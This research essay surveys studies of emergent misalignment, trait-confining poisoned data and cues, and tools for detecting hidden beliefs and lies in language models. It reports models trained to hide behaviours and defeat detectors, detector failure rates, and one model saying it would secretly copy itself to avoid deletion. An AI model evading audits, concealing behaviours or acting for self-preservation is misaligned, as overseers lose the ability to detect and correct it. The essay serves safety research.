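A value could be harder to isolate than a fact because it affects more tasks. Carelessness matters in nearly every task, while an oven temperature matters in few. Training may also favour simple, general traits over ones with exceptions, which seems to have happened when training a model on old bird names made it old-fashioned in general. Similarly, if we fine-tune a model on careless code, nothing in the examples teaches it to be careful elsewhere.

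The best-known evidence for this is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o to put security flaws in code without being asked to and without telling users. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

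Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Training on the same flawed code didn't either, on the usual tests, when the users had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching a class. So the models seem to have learned something about the intentions behind the code as well as how to write it.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Neel Nanda and colleagues compared this general change with a narrow one that affects only the subject of the training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general change much easier to learn, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang's team looked for a narrow alternative by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. They wanted to see whether any version would learn the advice equally well but behave better elsewhere,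 and found no meaningful difference. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the bad advice, the worse it behaved in general.

The general change may be easy because training on bad examples strengthens a character the model could already play. That would take less change than building a new habit for one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity linked to this broad misbehaviour. When the researchers removed these patterns throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random patterns left it at 27.5%. Adding the identified patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misbehave.

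Some researchers find the evidence for emergent misalignment less solid. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Models had also seemed to recover quickly after a little good training, but this largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads. How far it spreads is also less certain than whether it spreads at all.

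### Opinions, tastes and goblins

A value can spread to other topics even when it isn't malicious. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that leaned either right or left. The models moved in the same political direction as their training answers on criminal justice and the environment, and to some extent on holidays and food, but their opinions of jigsaw puzzles barely changed. A model trained on the right-leaning answers also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road.

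Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This changed its answers about economics nearly as much as fine-tuning did, but usually changed its answers on other subjects much less. An opinion trained into the weights seems to affect other subjects more than the same opinion given in a prompt.

These models may have picked up opinions that tend to go together in people, but those groupings don't always predict what a model will learn. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political views changed substantially, but they usually ended up similar to each other, with no clear liberal or conservative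 lean.

A habit can also spread while it appears to be confined. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT and accidentally rewarded it for metaphors about goblins and other creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Yet during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy personality as with it.

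The next model, GPT-5.5, was never released with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor did without that personality. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and suspects that the habit passed into later training through earlier models' answers.

### Asking for the trait during training

Researchers can limit this kind of spread by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and then removing the request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) call this inoculation prompting, in a paper of the same name. In their simplest example, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. The model normally learned to use both Spanish and capitals. But if every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed,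 though still often in capitals.

Training models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. The training data showed insecure code in the first, answers that cheated on their tasks in the second, and unpopular tastes in art and music in the third. Those tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made models broadly misaligned. The models still showed the narrow behaviour when the instruction was removed after training. A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well is fairly close to having an isolated bad value, though the behaviour may be only a habit.

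Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. They tested this by teaching a small model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association.

A belief doesn't necessarily work as well as an instruction, since Jose and Stastny's models became broadly misaligned despite their implanted belief that cheating was acceptable. Perhaps the belief didn't influence the models while they were cheating, whereas an instruction is in the model's context during every example.

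A model trained with inoculation can also still adopt the bad character when given a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the harmless details from Hitler's biography that Betley, Cocola and colleagues had used, adding an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Without the instruction, the model rarely or never called itself Hitler in nine of ten attempts, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated model did so nearly 100% of the time.

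Some of these models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character. The trait seems to have depended more on the prompt's wording than on its meaning. But training a model on its own answers can confine a trait more precisely. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. The model misbehaved in 21.6% of its responses to the original instruction if another model had written the training answers, and in 11.6% if it had written them itself. When trained on its own answers, it did not misbehave in response to two similar instructions with different meanings.

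### Learning when to behave differently

Adding good examples to the training data can confine a bad trait without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them general questions. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

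| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the training examples were ordinary conversations, the models seemed almost normal until a question resembled the insecure code. Training on helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the Python-format questions only 0.41% of the time, though this was still about ten times its rate on ordinary questions.

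Contrast can even help a model learn a trait it would otherwise have missed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied "poisoned" examples, which were chosen to give a model an unwanted trait but had little effect when used alone. When the researchers added similar but clean examples, the model learned the trait but showed it mainly when a cue found only in the poisoned examples was present.

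Clarke and colleagues' explanation resembles the way people identify allergies. Someone who feels ill after every almond cake can't tell whether the almonds or the flour is responsible, but if plain cakes cause no trouble, the almonds are the likely cause. Similarly, the model learns from clean examples that the task alone doesn't call for the trait, so it links the trait to the cue. The effect also appeared with harmless traits, including the 19th-century manner that models can learn from old bird names, and in a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. Most of the experiments used small language models, so the effect may differ in large ones. Even so, testing a batch of training data by itself may not reveal how it will affect a model when mixed with other data.

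Clean data usually worked best when it closely resembled the poisoned data. That may help explain why Graham and colleagues had less success when they mixed their economics data with an equal amount of general helpful answers. The left-leaning model kept about half of its political shift and still differed from the original on all ten political subjects tested, while the right-leaning model differed clearly on only two. The general answers may not have trained the models to keep their economic opinions from affecting their answers about crime.

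### Stated preferences and implanted beliefs

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) compares values and beliefs more directly. The researchers fine-tuned some models on liberal or conservative conversations and others on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The conversations changed the models' politics, with weaker effects on less related questions, and also affected a practical task that measured gender bias. The documents changed attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks.

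If values were easier to isolate, we would expect the opposite. But the two kinds of training also differed in subject and format. Training on conversations teaches a model how to respond to people, so it isn't surprising that it affected the model's responses more than training on documents did. Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents did affect practical tasks, so the result may not hold for beliefs in general.

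Beliefs about moral questions may be confined in a similar way. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports on a version of Qwen3-32B trained on about 6,900 documents in which researchers in 2027 had recognised some advanced AI systems as moral persons. The model did well on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief. In simulated conversations about AI welfare, it applied the finding to itself, although the documents covered only 11 other systems. In one conversation, it said it would secretly copy itself to another server to avoid deletion.

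But in most of the other scenarios, the model behaved much as it had before, even when another AI complained that it was doing degrading work without pay. The study was small, with five or fewer conversations per scenario for each model. The author suspects that the model needed a reminder, such as the year 2027, to use what it had learned, which would make the reminder an access condition for its new concern for AI systems.

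Training a model to state a falsehood can also change its values. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on slightly wrong maths, and to more than 60% after training on the most badly wrong maths. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the answers, the worse it behaved after training on them.

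They then trained the model on 12 false claims about events, one at a time, with two sets of answers for each claim. They produced one set by instructing a model to assert the claim and the other by describing to it a world in which the claim was true, then removed the instructions and descriptions before training. The answers based on a false world generally made the model believe the claim more deeply, according to a truth probe, and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims.

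Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that still represented the truth most strongly were the most misaligned (a correlation of 0.96, excluding an exception about Pluto). This complicates attempts to isolate a falsehood by leaving the truth intact elsewhere in the model, because a model that learns to assert something it still represents as false may learn to be dishonest more generally. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two sets of answers also differed in wording and the researchers didn't test synthetic document finetuning.

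### What decides whether a trait spreads?

A behaviour can spread or stay confined depending on the context in which a model learns it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 versions of two small models to mention goblins, reason briefly, flatter users or cheat on programming tasks. They taught each behaviour under 15 different instructions and tested whether it also appeared under the others. Behaviours learned under an instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread. Behaviours tended to stay more confined when they were learned under instructions that made the model's internal activity less like its usual activity, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

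Zhao and colleagues could also largely remove the boundary. They first trained a model to respond the same way with a "playful" instruction as without it, then taught it flattery under that instruction. Flattery was then less than 6 percentage points more common under the playful instruction than elsewhere, compared with 26 points when they skipped the first step.

A training penalty for responses that moved away from a chosen reference character could also strengthen the boundary. In trial-and-error training, this penalty reduced cheating from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every instruction tested, while the model still became more accurate. The penalty worked much like contrasting examples, since it specified what training should leave unchanged.

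Having contrasting examples in the training data seems to matter more than whether the trait is a value or a fact. Sutradhar and Roger needed ordinary examples to confine false facts to tagged contexts, and ordinary conversations largely confined the effects of training on insecure code to code-like questions. Simplicity helps explain what happens without such examples, because the model then has little reason to learn an exception. Subject matter affects how often a trait can appear and which other traits may come with it.

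Yudkowsky's asymmetry matters more when a trait is confined to a narrow context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip. A false belief about fish might eventually have led the model to make a wrong prediction about them. A malicious attitude towards people who fish needn't cause any wrong predictions, so training may never correct it unless someone happens to ask about fish.

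## How could an isolated false belief be found?

An isolated false belief is hard to find because it affects few answers, and a tester who doesn't know which ones may have to ask a great many questions before reaching one. Similarly, a tester who asked the model trained on poisonous fish recipes only about road trips would have found nothing wrong with it.

Suppose a false belief affects a model's answers to 1 in every 1,000 prompts, and a tester chooses prompts at random. Each prompt misses the belief with probability 0.999, so the chance that 1,000 prompts all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In general, if the belief affects a share p of prompts, n prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of reaching it, the tester needs about 3/p prompts.

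| Share of prompts affected | Chance that 1,000 prompts all miss | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost zero | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |

The same belief could still do a lot of damage. If it affects 1 in 1,000 prompts and the model answers a million prompts a day, it affects about 1,000 answers every day.

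The table's figures are also correct only if the tester recognises the falsehood whenever it affects an answer. If only a tenth of the affected answers are visibly wrong, a tester looking for a belief that affects 1 in 1,000 answers needs 30,000 prompts instead of 3,000.

A tester who can guess the access condition needs far fewer questions. If the belief affects 1 in 10 questions about ovens, 30 questions about ovens will probably reveal it. But if the tester guesses wrong and asks only about tides, they won't find it however many questions they ask.

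Text that a model writes can sometimes show an investigator what to test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find. Some of these models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI investigator that could only chat with them rarely noticed. Sheshadri and colleagues then had the models write the user's side of conversations as well. The models wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another.

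### Questions that don't mention the belief

A model may use a belief about cake temperatures only when asked about them directly, so its answer may not show what it uses elsewhere. A task that depends on the belief without mentioning it is often more informative.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used this approach on models they had trained to believe either that the user was a woman or that the user was a man, and to deny knowing. They asked for a French translation of a message about going to a bakery and being pleased with the trip. The French words for "gone" and "pleased" change with the speaker's gender, and a model that believed the user was a woman used the feminine forms, "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

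On tasks like this, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the implanted belief 78% of the time. Even a perfectly consistent model wouldn't reach 100%, because some answers can avoid gender. An older model that other researchers had trained to believe the user was a woman still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time, so the training had apparently not instilled that belief very well.

Comparing direct and indirect questions can suggest how a belief is isolated. For the bakery model, the main possibilities are:

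| Asked for the temperature | Estimating the oven's wear | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 450°F | Assumes 450°F | A well-connected false belief |
| 450°F | Assumes 350°F | A belief isolated from inference, a role or a reflex |
| 350°F | Assumes 450°F | A false belief that the model hides, or uses only in some tasks |

Actions can be better evidence than statements, but only if we know what the agent wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we can assume it wants things like food and safety. It is much less clear what a language model wants. If a model sets the oven to 450°F for a cake, it may believe cakes need that temperature, or it may just want to finish quickly.

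The same paper suggests changing the situation to distinguish a habit from a strategy. A dog may whine at the door because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden, or because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. If it keeps whining when the owner clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. Similarly, we could ask the bakery model about meringues, which need a cool oven. If it still answers 450°F, it may be repeating a number without using any beliefs about baking.

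Asking for criticism can reveal a conflict even when the tester doesn't know the truth. One copy of the model writes an answer, and a fresh copy looks for mistakes in it. If they disagree, the model has conflicting information. This test would have exposed the false law of gravity but not the false result of the Kansas vote, which the model repeated even as a critic.

All these tests need a comparison with a model told to pretend the claim is true, because a test that the pretending model also passes doesn't measure belief. Even a test in which acting on the falsehood would be dangerous isn't conclusive, since models sometimes stay in a role when someone could get hurt.

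A tester's prompt can also change what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes telling Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When Gemini was playing a secret agent or another character from the MASK honesty benchmark, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. The paper suggests that models may take a prompt more seriously when it is plausible. So a contradiction between two conversations may only show that one of the prompts was persuasive.

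### How truth probes are trained

Researchers can also look inside the model. To train a simple truth probe, they:

1. Collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru".
2. Give each statement to the model and record its internal activity, h, at a chosen point in the network.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that make the following number close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones:

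P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

4. Test the probe on statements about other subjects.

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the activity. The training changes only the probe, not the model.

A truth probe can't find false beliefs by itself, because someone still has to know that the claim is wrong. If the model sincerely believes that cakes bake at 450°F, a perfect probe will show that the model represents this as true, just as it does for a correct belief. The probe may be more useful for finding beliefs isolated by context, because a tester could probe one sentence in hundreds of situations and check whether the reading changes.

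A lie detector is even less suited to finding an isolated false belief. It is meant to flag statements that the speaker believes to be false, so it should not flag a sincere mistake. It could still help if the model has the true belief in the same context and is only outputting "450°F".

### Objections to probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two well-known kinds of probe. The probes often failed on statements like those in their training data but with "not" added, although a person who knows that Paris is in France also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false.

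They also argued that a probe could give the right answers for the wrong reason. The true statements in the probe's training set may also be the ones that most people believe, so the probe may learn to detect popularity instead of truth. Such a probe would be especially misleading about an implanted falsehood such as "cakes bake at 450°F", which it would mark as false because few people believe it, even if the model believed it.

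Bürger and colleagues partly answered the first objection in 2024. They found that models represent truth in a way that works for statements with and without "not", alongside a second signal that reverses when "not" appears. A probe trained only on positive statements can confuse the two signals, but one trained on both kinds of statement can separate them. The probe could still be detecting something else that usually goes with truth.

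*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that to test a detector, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes, and finding that out is the original problem. It adds that implanting a belief doesn't avoid this, because researchers still have to check whether the model adopted it.

The other problem is that a model may have no internal signal to detect. A chess program can often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without representing the idea of a discovered attack. It finds each move by search. A model might similarly act as if cakes bake at 450°F without any part of its activity marking that claim as true.

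### How well do lie detectors work?

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve the labelling problem by training 13 models that revealed their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but denied them in their answers. They then tested several detectors, training the probes separately for each model:

- The Apollo probe learns from the model's activity while it reads true and false statements with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
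- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activity as it answers yes or no to a question about whether it has just lied.
- The unrelated-questions detector uses the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.

The table shows their median balanced accuracy, which is the average of their success rates on lies and on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.50.

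| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detectors were generally better at catching lies caused by a model's prompt when the model was more capable, in tests on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights. This is some evidence that stronger models represent honesty more clearly. But the detectors mostly failed on lies that came from training, which are more relevant to a belief hidden in a model's weights.

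Another AI that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained models, scoring 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that it did so well partly because they had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Even a fairly good lie detector produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Earlier researchers reported that the Apollo method caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the 96% figure to 73.2%. If 3 of 3,000 answers were lies, the corrected detector would catch about 2 of them and also flag about 30 honest answers. An evaluator would have to investigate roughly 16 alarms for each lie it caught.

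A model can also learn to avoid detection. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and describes a model trained to defeat that method. The paper recommends using the method alongside other checks.

### Turning internal activity into words

A truth probe can test only the statements someone thinks to give it. Newer tools describe a model's activity in ordinary language, so they might reveal a belief nobody thought to test. One such tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. Researchers usually train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as what was in the other model's prompt.

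A natural language autoencoder doesn't need those answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a sample of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in activity.

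The method helped Anthropic find something like a false belief that had arisen by accident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. One of the prompts mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

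Such tools can also pick up suspicions that a model doesn't mention. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on this research, reports that the descriptions showed Claude suspecting a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Researchers who had implanted in a model the belief that it wasn't being tested could use the same method to check whether the suspicion remained.

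But the descriptions can include invented details. If a text is about a dynasty, for example, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words. So one description that mentions a 450°F oven would be a reason to investigate, but not enough to conclude that the model believes cakes need that temperature.

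The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched something Claude was using. Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activity mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, converted both descriptions back into activity, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activity. Claude then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

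### Can an investigator use these tools?

A tool can produce good evidence that an investigator fails to use. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 examine one of their models, usually with one extra tool, and then make ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another AI, which knew the answer, checked whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated the test 16 times for each model and tool.

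| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

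The honesty tool did harm because models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. In other cases, the investigator ignored useful tools. For example, one tool let it have the model continue texts that the investigator had to write itself, but in two thirds of its attempts it never used this tool.

Activation oracles sometimes helped a great deal. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and 14 of 16 with an oracle. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when it could have the model continue many varied texts, without looking inside the model.

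The investigator's success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. They taught some models their behaviour through synthetic documents and others through example conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. On the models with 22.2% average success, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with ordinary chat alone.

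These success rates also depend on someone who knows the answer checking the guesses. A real auditor would have to test each of the ten guesses. Most of the hidden behaviours are habits or loyalties, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. A model with a false belief about ovens might be harder to audit, because nothing in its manner would seem suspicious.

### Traces of the training

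Training can leave clues inside a model even when its answers look normal. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues gave the same unrelated text to models before and after narrow fine-tuning. The difference in internal activity between the two versions often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified that difference, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning documents. An AI investigator with access to these differences identified the subject much more accurately than one that could only ask questions.

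This might expose a model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F, even if nobody asked the model about cakes. It would point the investigator to baking, but wouldn't identify which of the model's beliefs about baking were false.

A false belief that arose in ordinary training probably wouldn't leave the same traces. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, and suspected that they came from the model learning a narrow set of documents too closely. A false belief from ordinary training might come from a few bad web pages among billions of others. Researchers would also have no copy of the model that lacked only those pages to compare it with. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models, which were also narrowly fine-tuned, may be easier to audit than models whose problems developed more diffusely.

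The Russian replies show that researchers can sometimes trace a mistaken belief to ordinary training data. But that belief produced a strange and obvious behaviour, which gave them a reason to investigate. People might never notice a wrong oven temperature that appeared in one answer in a thousand.

### What a clean result means

Cooney and colleagues think it is plausible that lie detection will be one useful tool among many. But they think it is far from being able to support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal.

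Detectors that read a model's written reasoning did best in Cooney and colleagues' tests, but they may become less effective if models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that this shift has made Anthropic's interpretability team more concerned that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning. Lindsey concludes that improving, evaluating and deploying tools that read a model's internal activity is becoming more urgent. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

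Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but the tests may share a weakness. If two detectors each miss 40% of false beliefs for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 16%. If they miss the same beliefs because those beliefs appear only in a rare context, the second detector adds almost nothing.

The fewer prompts a false belief affects, the less evidence a clean test result provides against it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a false belief affecting 1 in 1,000 prompts. If the evaluator tests 3,000 random prompts and finds nothing, and would have recognised the falsehood, that estimate should fall to about 0.5%. If the suspected belief affects only 1 in 100,000 prompts, the same result should lower the estimate only to 9.7%.

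Both calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the model's real work. If the evaluator tested the model on writing recipes and the bakery then uses it to run the ovens, the evaluator will need to test it again on that job.
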